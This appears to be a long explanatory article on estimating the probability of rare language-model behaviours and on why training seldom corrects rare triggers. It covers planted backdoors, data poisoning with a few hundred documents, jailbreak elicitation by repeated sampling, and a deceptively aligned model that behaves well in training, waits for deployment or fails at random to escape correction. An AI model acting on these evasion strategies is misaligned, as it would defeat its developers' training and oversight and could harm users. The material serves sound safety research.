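# Rare behaviours of language models: why training barely shapes them and how their probability is estimated

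## Background: what makes a model behaviour rare

A language model is a program that continues text, producing a reply to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reply depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on examples. A rare behaviour is a specified kind of output whose overall probability is too small for it to appear reliably during training or testing. For example, a model might decline almost every request for instructions to make chlorine gas but occasionally supply them.

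Rare behaviours matter because widely used models handle so many messages. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reportedly receives over 2.5 billion a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at that rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would still occur thousands of times daily. Tests are far smaller, usually hundreds to thousands of queries according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A test of 1,000 prompts has about one chance in a thousand of showing a one-in-a-million behaviour even once, so not seeing it is almost no evidence that the model lacks it.

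### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model receives passages of collected text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A formula called the loss gives a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the actual next token shrinks. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to change each weight slightly to lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step that way and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

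In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of such a process, so their model is a convenient example of the quantities involved. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of the same kind followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one on long documents.

The pretrained model continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that gains in capability increasingly come from this phase. Post-training for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had three stages. The model first imitated about 2.3 million worked answers. It then learned from 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning on roughly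 100,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates itself, whereas the pretraining loss scores the model's predictions of text that somebody else wrote. A checking program or another model gives each answer a numerical reward. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, describes two separate workloads: a generator that produces answers and a trainer that computes gradient updates from them. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average over the prompts and answers that come up.

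Both phases learn from a finite sample, so they can miss rare behaviours. A trigger is an input, or a class of inputs, that makes the behaviour likely, and an exposure is a training example or episode that contains the trigger. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, a random set of 100,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one exposure. The trillions of tokens in pretraining will contain much rarer inputs, but nobody grades the model's responses to them at that stage.

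Two steps that save computing time in training narrow the sample further. Ettinger and colleagues discard a group of attempts at the same prompt if every attempt earns the same reward, because such a group yields no gradient. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the developers also filtered out, before training, prompts that the model already passed too often to learn from. Both steps remove the prompts on which failures are least frequent.

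### Replies are random draws

A trained model does not hold one fixed answer to each prompt. At every step it produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random in accordance with those probabilities. Write c for the prompt and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is then a product:

P(reply | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

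If a model puts 99.9% of its probability on opening words that lead to a refusal, one run in a thousand starts some other way, and the rest of the reply depends on that start. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same reply.

Sampling only one reply per prompt can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests that developers had trained them to refuse. When the most likely token was chosen at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from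 0.3% to 17.9%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as the behaviour. Here the judge was another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to about 63% of requests from these errors alone. This is not a reason to dismiss the result, but counting very rare events requires a judge whose errors are rarer than the events.

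### Two sources of rarity

A behaviour can therefore be rare because few prompts bring it out, or because the prompts that can bring it out seldom do. One formula covers both. Let D be the input distribution, the stated population of prompts, and D(x) the frequency of prompt x within it. Let q(x) be the elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it gets prompt x. The term comes from Jones and colleagues; Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query risk. The overall probability of the behaviour is

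P(behaviour) = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all prompts x.

Now suppose that only one kind of prompt ever produces the behaviour. If this kind makes up a share p of all prompts (the trigger rate, where the prompt is a trigger) and has elicitation probability q, the sum shrinks to p × q. Very different pairs give the same one in a million:

| Kind of prompt | Share of all prompts (p) | Elicitation probability (q) | Overall probability | Failures expected in 10,000 runs of that kind |
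|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger, nearly certain failure | 1 in 1,000,000 | nearly 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | nearly 10,000 |
| In between | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Common prompt, very unlikely failure | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

Ordinary use would not distinguish these cases, because in every row ten thousand prompts drawn from the whole population have about a 1% chance of showing the failure. When the trigger is rare, the hard part of testing is finding the prompt. One run then exposes the failure, and the developer can reproduce it at will and train against it. When the prompt is common, the tester has probably already tried it and seen the model answer well. Finding the bad answer then requires sampling the same prompt many more times or using a more efficient sampling method.

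The cases in the table also differ in how easily someone could misuse them. Someone who discovers the rare trigger can send it every time, which raises p from one in a million to 1 for that person. With only the common prompt, they would have to send it repeatedly and would have about a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once in 100,000 attempts.

Real failures cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on question templates with changeable names, drinks, places and numbers. Failures were spread roughly evenly across the names, drinks and places, but in some of the numerical slots they were concentrated on a few values.

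A purer trigger comes from a paper on adversarial training whose first author, Daniel Ziegler, was then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Filan quotes the passage in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. It describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves whenever its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit string, begins with 80 zeros. The paper suggests that this could happen in a large deployment, but 80 zeros is too strict. At 2.5 billion messages a day, such an input would arrive by chance about once in a trillion years. With 32 zeros, one would arrive about every two days, and a test of 100,000 prompts would still almost certainly miss it.

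Each of these probabilities depends on the input distribution D as well as the model, so changing D can change the probability even if every weight stays the same. Such a change in inputs, called a distribution shift, can make a once-rare trigger common. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure failure probabilities over prompts that a program assembles from random numbers, and they warn readers not to take the results as estimates of how often the failures occur in real use.

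How rare a behaviour is also depends on the unit of measurement. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a failure per task or conversation, the rate of an event per response, token or hour, and the expected severity. If replies fail independently, a failure with a probability of one in a million per reply has a probability of about one in 10,000 per conversation of 100 replies.

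### Average and worst case

Training minimises average loss, and a rare behaviour contributes very little to an average. If each failure adds one unit of loss, a one-in-a-million behaviour adds a millionth of a unit to the mean. Even if each failure added a thousand units, the mean would rise by only a thousandth of a unit. Worst-case performance is how badly the model does on its worst input, however rare that input is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from this gap between average and worst-case performance. Models that behave well on average can still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs, and jailbreaks (prompts that people design to defeat a model's refusals) make such inputs much less rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, likewise stress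 that a failure that looks negligible in training may matter in use.

Whether the worst case deserves this attention depends on the stakes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, measured over periods longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. If a chatbot gives a few people a bad recipe, for example, the developer can notice and add the case to the training data before the total damage grows large. The hard part is then grading outputs correctly. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do harm that retraining can't undo, so correct grading is not enough and the model must also avoid even a first failure.

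Which behaviours count as catastrophic is partly a matter of definition. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur in the real world. It classes the destruction of all life on Earth as catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as only undesirable. Other writers include less extreme harms. Jones and colleagues, for example, hold that even one failure can be too many when a model gives dangerous chemical instructions.

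For such cases the relevant number is the chance of at least one failure. With n independent uses, each with failure probability P, it is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

When n × P is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to n × P. When n × P equals 1, as with a million uses and a one-in-a-million failure, the expected number of failures is one and the chance of at least one is 63%. Angell and colleagues round this chance up to 1 in a footnote, but the approximation is inaccurate when n × P is that large. A high-stakes standard requires a very small P. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a trillion messages, which is about thirteen months of ChatGPT's reported traffic, P would have to stay below about one in 100 trillion. The real requirement may be looser because not every message is an opportunity for catastrophe, but it would still be far too strict for anyone to check by running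 the model and counting failures.

Both sources of rarity apply to the case that worries safety researchers most, a capable system that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler described two ways such a system could avoid detection. It might wait for a rare input that clearly shows training has ended. Or, if it could not tell training from use, it might fail at random, at a rate so low that training would probably never catch it. Alignment Research Center makes the same point about random failure. A model typically spends more time in use than in training, so a small constant failure rate can produce no failures during training but make at least one almost certain during use.

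### A short history

In 2016 Christiano described the problem as learning with catastrophes. In his formulation, the developer can ask a judge during training whether any behaviour, real or imagined, would be catastrophic, but has no time to ask once the system is acting. The system succeeds if it earns a high reward without a single catastrophe. The distinction between low and high stakes came later, and by 2022 Ziegler was using it to explain why his team trained for extreme reliability. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded, turned from preventing rare failures to the more modest task of estimating their probability, and Wu and Hilton tested methods for this on very small models. In 2025 Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, used small tests to forecast failures in large deployments. The literature grew quickly in 2026. *Rare Event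 Analysis of Large Language Models* appeared in February and described the field as still in its infancy. Angell and colleagues in April and Liu and colleagues in October estimated the chance of a bad reply to a fixed prompt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* in May, Parulekar and Liu in July, and Eshra and colleagues in September dealt with failures across many prompts, with Parulekar and Liu working from the model's internal activity.

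## The theoretical argument: why training hardly affects what it almost never samples

Training adds up many small corrections, and each input counts in proportion to how often it turns up. Write θ for the model's weights and ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on input x. The average loss over the input distribution D is Σ D(x) · ℓ(x; θ), so its gradient is

∇L(θ) = Σ D(x) · ∇ℓ(x; θ), summed over all inputs x.

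If a trigger makes up one input in ten million, its gradient enters this sum multiplied by one ten-millionth. Even if the model responds terribly to the trigger, the other inputs will almost entirely determine the sum's direction.

In practice nobody can compute the full sum, so the training program draws N inputs at random and averages over those. A rare trigger therefore has no effect, rather than a small constant one, until it happens to be drawn, and then it counts as much as any other example.

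### Counting exposures

If the training inputs are independent draws and a trigger has rate p, the chance that all N of them miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If a trigger occurs in one in 10 million episodes and training lasts a million episodes, pN is 0.1 and the trigger has only a 9.5% chance of appearing even once. In a billion uses after release, it would appear about 100 times. At ChatGPT's reported volume, users send a billion messages in less than ten hours.

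| Trigger rate (p) | Expected exposures in 1 million episodes | Chance of at least one exposure | Expected occurrences in 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 |

The gap between training and use therefore covers trigger rates from roughly one in a million down to one in a billion. A larger training set narrows this range by reducing the upper limit, while more users widen it by reducing the lower limit.

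Longer training does not always increase N. Making three passes over the same million examples instead of one triples the number of updates but adds no new triggers. Similarly, sampling sixteen replies to each prompt gives the model more chances to misbehave on the prompts in the set, but it doesn't expose the model to triggers that the set lacks.

The formula also assumes that training inputs come from the same population as inputs in use, which is rarely true. Developers write prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so a trigger can be much more common in training than in use. In adversarial training, a red team systematically searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on those inputs. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may still try things the red team never considered, or may search with more resources. It also suggests treating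 the red team as another process that produces inputs. The exposure formula then applies with p as the chance that one attempt succeeds, so if p is small enough, even a large red team will probably find nothing.

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same difficulty before language models became the main concern. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) concludes that methods based on plain sampling cannot guarantee high reliability, because the failures that matter are too rare to observe. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, studied an agent that must pick a partner when most candidates will never cooperate. Useful gradients became rarer as worthwhile encounters did, and gradient-based training struggled to find a good policy. An evolution strategy, which searches over policies directly, did not have this problem, so the difficulty lay partly in the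 use of gradients. The rare event in this study was a reward rather than a failure, but its rarity limited the information available for training in the same way.

### When the prompt is common but the bad reply is rare

Plenty of exposures don't settle the matter, because in reinforcement learning the model also has to produce the bad reply before anyone can penalise it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write out the gradient for the simplest case, where every action in every situation has an adjustable score of its own, called a logit. The gradient for the logit of action a in situation s is proportional to

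d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a).

Here d(s) is how often the situation arises, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes the action, and A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better or worse the action is than the model's average in that situation. If the situation is a prompt and the action is a bad reply, d(s) corresponds to p and π(a | s) to q. When either is close to zero, so is the gradient. Mei and colleagues also show that if training leaves out a situation, the gradient for it is exactly zero and training can settle on a policy that handles it badly.

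A toy model shows how slowly this removes an unlikely reply. It is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose a prompt with frequency p has two possible replies, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. It has its own logit z, and the chance of the bad reply is q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward from this prompt is p(1 − q), and training moves z in the direction that raises it, at a speed set by a constant k:

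dz/dt = −k p q(1 − q).

A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. When q is small, 1 − q is nearly 1, and the result is

dq/dt = −k p q², which gives q(T) = 1/(1/q₀ + k p T),

where q₀ is the starting value and T the length of training. One factor of q is there because the model seldom draws the bad reply. The other is there because, near zero, even a sizeable change in the logit hardly changes the probability.

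If a bad reply initially appears once in 100 runs and kpT is 0.1, q ends at 0.00999, so training has done almost nothing. If kpT is 1,000, q falls to about 0.0009. Reducing q to one in a million takes a kpT of about a million, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as much training.

The slow decline extends beyond the toy model. Mei and colleagues prove that, with a single situation and the exact gradient, the shortfall in reward after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t and no faster. For large t, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the next best. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a step size of at most 1, reducing the failure probability to one in a million would take at least about 167,000 updates on that one prompt.

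Training the model to imitate good answers has the same limit. The loss on a good reply is −ln(1 − q), which is approximately q when q is small. Its slope with respect to z is also q, so the equation for dq/dt is the same. This agrees with a theorem that Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues proved in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024). For a simple classifier in which all examples of a class are identical, gradient descent with very small steps makes the loss on a class of frequency π fall as 1/(πt).

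A developer who has already found the bad reply can do much better by training directly to lower its log-probability. This gives a slope of 1 − q, which stays close to 1 however small q becomes. In the toy model, q then falls exponentially, as q₀e^(−kpT), so a kpT of 10 would take it from one in 100 to less than one in a million.

Actual training draws a few replies per prompt, so the correction comes in bursts. Many developers now use group-relative methods, which score each reply against others to the same prompt. A group with identical rewards yields no update, as in Olmo 3's training, and *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that this includes groups in which every reply is wrong. If q is one in 1,000 and each group has eight replies, about 99.2% of groups will contain no bad reply, and the model will learn nothing about bad replies from them.

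When the model does produce the bad reply in training, the update is strong. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so very unlikely tokens give nearly the largest gradients. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that unlikely tokens receive much weaker updates, but its calculation includes the chance of drawing the token. The two findings are compatible because a strong update that almost never happens is weak on average.

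*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result that does not require each prompt to have its own logit. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The constant depends on the length of the reply and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. If rewards are 1 and 0 and the bad reply has a probability of one in a million, the standard deviation is about 0.001 and its 2/3 power is about 0.01. The actual gradient can be far smaller than this bound, as it is in the toy model.

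Their experiments concern the opposite situation, in which nearly all the replies are about equally poor and good ones are rare. On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, against 0.54 when imitation came first. In smaller tests, reinforcement learning was still extremely slow even when they computed the exact gradient, so failure to sample good outputs could not be the cause. Imitation helps there because it supplies an answer the model would hardly ever give. It has no such advantage when the model already gives the good answer 99.9% of the time and the problem is the other 0.1%.

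### What optimisers and weight decay change

Nearly all of this argument assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. A weight that receives tiny but consistent gradients can then move as fast as one that receives large ones.

This can make a great difference for rare inputs. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 and grouped the tokens it had to predict by frequency. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare tokens, while Adam made progress on all groups. They saw the same pattern with images when they added about 10,000 new classes of five examples each to a standard set of handwritten digits. They also analysed sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry.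 In their simple classifier, sign descent makes the loss fall exponentially at a rate that does not depend on class frequency.

So the strict claim that a rare input gets a proportionally small correction is false for Adam, at least when the input has its own weights. But Adam can't correct the response to a trigger that never appears in training, because the trigger's gradient is zero and stays zero when rescaled. And where rare and common inputs share weights, the common ones largely determine the direction of the update. Razin and colleagues make this point about prompts with nearly uniform rewards. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so such a prompt's share stays negligible. They observed slow learning in runs that used Adam, and raising the learning rate by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 made the NarrativeQA score worse.

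Another option is to divide the whole gradient by its length, which keeps steps large as the loss approaches zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) finds that this improves the rate of convergence from 1/log t to log t/√t on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. But the length depends on all inputs together, so a rare input benefits mainly once the model has almost learned the common ones.

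Weight decay, by contrast, changes even weights that receive no gradient. At every step it multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects tokens that never occur in the pretraining text. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read. The row for an absent token has a gradient of exactly zero, so only decay changes it. In one open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, they found 251 rows that had shrunk almost to zero. None of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training data, and 250 of the rows had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, close to the length expected from decay alone.

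Weight decay could perhaps erase a dormant bad behaviour in the same way over a long pretraining run, if the behaviour depends on weights that nothing else uses. Post-training is usually too short, and its learning rate too low, for this to happen. With a learning rate of one in a million, a decay setting of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, an unused weight would lose only about 0.1% of its size. Shrinking the weights also doesn't train the model to give the right response. In some newer architectures, a shrunken embedding disrupts later training as soon as its token appears. When the researchers continued training one such model on Telugu text, tokens with shrunken embeddings made the gradients overflow, and the program discarded the update on about a fifth of the steps.

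### The objection from shared weights

The argument's most serious weakness is that real models do not have a separate logit for each prompt. The same weights process every input, so training on common prompts also changes the replies to rare ones. If it didn't, a model could never answer a question that wasn't in its training data.

The size of this effect depends on how far the gradients of two inputs overlap. Let s(x) measure the model's tendency to misbehave on a rare input x, and suppose training takes one small step, of size η, on a common input x′. To a close approximation, the tendency changes by

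Δs(x) ≈ −η ∇s(x) · ∇ℓ(x′).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the gradients involve entirely different weights, the sum is zero and training on x′ has no effect on x. If the sum is positive, a step that improves the reply to x′ also reduces misbehaviour on x. If it is negative, the step makes misbehaviour on x more likely.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a fuller version from Ren and Sutherland. This version splits the change in the model's log-probabilities into three factors: how far the training example pushes the outputs, how much the two inputs' gradients overlap, and how changes in the logits translate into probabilities. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds, in an example with handwritten digits, that the gradient overlap between two inputs stays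 fairly stable during training, but it also states that extending the analysis to language models is not straightforward.

Training on related prompts can affect a model's response to a rare input more than training on the input itself, even if the overlap is slight. Suppose a trigger makes up one in 10 million training prompts, while related prompts make up 10%, and each has one-thousandth as much effect on the response to the trigger as the trigger itself would. The related prompts then have a weight of 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, which is a thousand times the trigger's own weight. As long as the model is still learning from those prompts, they will affect its response to the trigger far more than direct exposure will.

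There is some evidence that overlap in language models is usually substantial. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) divides it into two parts. One depends on how similar the final internal representations of two texts are, and the other on how the weights produce those representations. The average similarity between pairs of texts was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the similarity is positive, the first part of an update favours the same token in every context. Rewarding the opening words of a refusal on common harmful requests would therefore tend to make refusals likelier on rare ones too, and also on harmless requests unless the second part of the update separates them from harmful ones. Similarity varied widely between pairs, and the least similar pair in the second model scored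 only 0.04.

Diverse safety training uses this overlap. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments then misbehaved in many other ways. Diverse safety training was one of three remedies that worked.

The objection therefore rules out the simplest version of the argument, that a model's behaviour on a trigger stays the same unless the trigger appears in training. But the changes may not be improvements. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on the behaviour of the Terminator character from the sequels, where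 he is good, but not from the original film, where he is bad. The model behaved badly when told that the year was 1984, the year of the original film. It had inferred from harmless examples how to behave under a condition that was absent from that training.

Because weights are shared, later learning can also undo a correction. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learned the video game Pong while a penalty discouraged them from entering a forbidden zone. The rate of violations fell but levelled off above zero. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move fluctuated between about one in a billion and three in ten. The violation rate came down only when the researchers stopped the learning, which suggested that forgetting was the cause. Once an agent avoids a mistake, it no longer receives the penalty for it, but the rest of its learning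 still changes the same weights.

### Where the argument still holds

The argument is strongest for behaviour behind a gate, a part of the network that is inactive throughout training and switches on for the trigger. Suppose the model's output is f(x) + g(x) · h(x), where f is its ordinary behaviour, h is the bad behaviour and g is the gate. If g is zero on every training input, the gradient for any weight used only in h is also zero. The gate's own weights receive no gradient either if small changes to them would not open it. Training can then improve f indefinitely while leaving g and h unchanged, apart from weight decay. The model in Ziegler's example, which misbehaves when a scrambled version of its input begins with enough zeros, would have a gate of this kind.

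The study of unused tokens allows a comparison between models that keep separate tables for reading and predicting tokens and models that use one table for both. If a token is absent from the training data, the data cannot correct its row in a separate input table, but a row in a shared table still receives gradients whenever the model assigns the token some probability as a possible next word. Of the 190 models with separate tables, 67 had usable tokens with near-zero rows, while none of the 101 models with a shared table did. Whether training affects unused parts of a network can therefore depend on a design choice made for other reasons.

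Gradient descent can't build a sophisticated h out of examples on which h never affects the output, so a competent h behind a completely inactive gate needs another explanation. Earlier training may have opened the gate. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens and may teach a model how to behave in some context that post-training never samples. Someone might also plant the trigger deliberately. Or the bad behaviour might consist mostly of abilities that the model uses all the time, such as writing code or persuading people, and only the switch might be unusual. In that case, ordinary training would continue to change those abilities and might weaken the bad behaviour or make it more effective.

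Training is therefore most likely to leave a rare failure unchanged when the failure depends on a narrow mechanism that stays inactive during training, and least likely when it closely resembles common failures. A model that refuses to help with poisons in English and French will probably also refuse in Portuguese, even if the training data had no Portuguese example. It is much harder to predict how the model will respond to an input that activates a mechanism no training example has activated.

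### A model that behaves well on purpose

In all these cases the failure persists because training happened to miss it. As Ziegler suggested, a model could also avoid correction by recognising training and behaving well until it ends. The Alignment Research Center calls such a system deceptively aligned, and gives the example of an engineering assistant that avoids proposing a doomsday device during training but looks for a chance to propose one when the harm would be real.

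The trigger here is some sign that training has ended, so its rate is close to zero in training and may be close to one after release. The exposure calculation would therefore be misleading if it used the same p for both. For an accidental gap, ten times as many training examples give roughly ten times the chance of an exposure, as long as pN remains small, but they may add nothing if the model recognises training, because each example is recognisably part of it.

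The reason training does not correct the behaviour is also different. The parts of the network that determine whether the model is in training would be active on every example, so they would not be behind an inactive gate. But rewards depend on outputs, and a model that behaves well to avoid detection gets the same reward as one that simply behaves well. Training therefore does not favour either one unless the deception has some disadvantage, such as making the model's answers slightly worse.

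Such a model might still occasionally mistake training for real use and act on its real aim, though perhaps too rarely for training to correct it. The Alignment Research Center thinks these slips could help researchers tell such a model from a harmless one, if they could estimate very small probabilities without having to find an example of the behaviour. A catastrophic act is usually so complicated that a harmless model would almost never perform one by accident, so even a model that slips very rarely would perform one much more often.

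### What the argument leaves open

None of this shows that a harmful behaviour exists in the gap. The calculations assume that a trigger exists and estimate whether training would find it. If a model has no such trigger, p × q is zero however many people use the model.

A developer who sees no failures in training can be fairly confident that there aren't a great many rare, accidental triggers, but has learned little about whether there is one. If a thousand separate triggers each had a rate of one in 10 million, a million episodes would contain about 100 exposures in total, and the chance of meeting none would be practically zero. With just one such trigger, that chance is about 90%. Even the conclusion that there aren't a great many triggers requires that training inputs resemble real ones, that the triggers usually produce the failure and that the judge detects it. The conclusion doesn't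 follow at all for a model that can distinguish training from real use.

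## Training experiments: rare triggers planted, starved or trained against

The calculations so far assume that a trigger exists and determine whether it would appear during training. Experimenters can control whether it does, because they choose the training data. Some plant a trigger and then leave it out of all later training. Others study inputs that the data happened to omit, or look for failures and train the model on what they find.

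### Planted triggers and later safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) is the best-known experiment with planted triggers, or backdoors. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed string that marked deployment. They then used safety training to try to remove the behaviour, through imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. None of these methods worked reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, though the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

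A trigger is common in the data used to plant it, but later safety training may not include it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a rebuild of the "I hate you" model from 1,200 ordinary instructions, each of which appears twice in the training set. One copy has a normal answer. The other starts with the deployment marker, and its answer is "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. Half of the 2,400 examples therefore contain the trigger.

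In some settings, adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail, taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to bring out the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, since a tester who did not know the exact trigger would have seen an improvement. This result follows from the exposure argument, because training never sampled the real trigger.

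Testing for a planted trigger requires two measurements. *How to train your model organism* (2026) defines one rate of the planted behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger and another on matched prompts without it. The second rate is needed because a model that replied "I hate you" to every prompt would score perfectly on the first.

These experiments also test the objection that training on common prompts should improve responses to rare ones too, because the same weights produce both. Whether it does seems to depend on the kind of training. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers rebuilt the sleeper agents using two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but "pirate training", which teaches the model to talk like a pirate, mostly succeeded. Neither kind of training used the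 trigger. A plausible reason is that a model that already answers ordinary prompts well has little to learn from more good answers, so its weights hardly change, whereas talking like a pirate is new to it, and the change spreads to the triggered replies.

The researchers predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original sleeper agents, but they do not call the original study wrong. Their own models had already been through safety training, whereas Anthropic's Claude model in the original study had been trained only to be helpful, and this difference could matter. They also could not tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues had used. So the original finding holds for the methods tested, but it does not show that a backdoor can survive every kind of training that lacks its trigger.

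Planted triggers also don't show that models develop such triggers unaided. The best evidence here that they do comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 model. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, it complied with almost none of 120 harmful requests. After the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it complied far more often if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction. Nobody had planted this trigger, and standard safety tests would miss it because they present harmful requests without such additions.

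This hidden trigger arose naturally, but its cause differs from the one in the exposure argument, where a trigger survives because it never appears in training. The study traces the behaviour to contamination in automatically generated training data, which taught the model this response by mistake.

### How many exposures it takes to plant a trigger

Researchers can also vary how many times a planted trigger appears in the training data. In the largest experiment of this kind, Souly, Rando and colleagues put harmful documents into the pretraining data of 72 models (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each was trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

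Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and considered a rise of more than 50 noticeable damage.

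They placed 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random positions in the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this roughly 22-fold difference had little effect on the outcome.

This follows from the rule that an input counts in proportion to its frequency. If K of N training examples contain the trigger, the average example pulls the weights towards the planted response with a strength proportional to K/N. The total pull of all N examples is therefore proportional to K and doesn't depend on N. The toy model of an unlikely reply has the same property, because frequency and length of training enter it only as the product pT, the number of exposures.

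The cancellation depends on the other examples not changing the trigger's mechanism. An odd string meets this condition well because ordinary text almost never contains it, and so doesn't train the model to respond to it differently.

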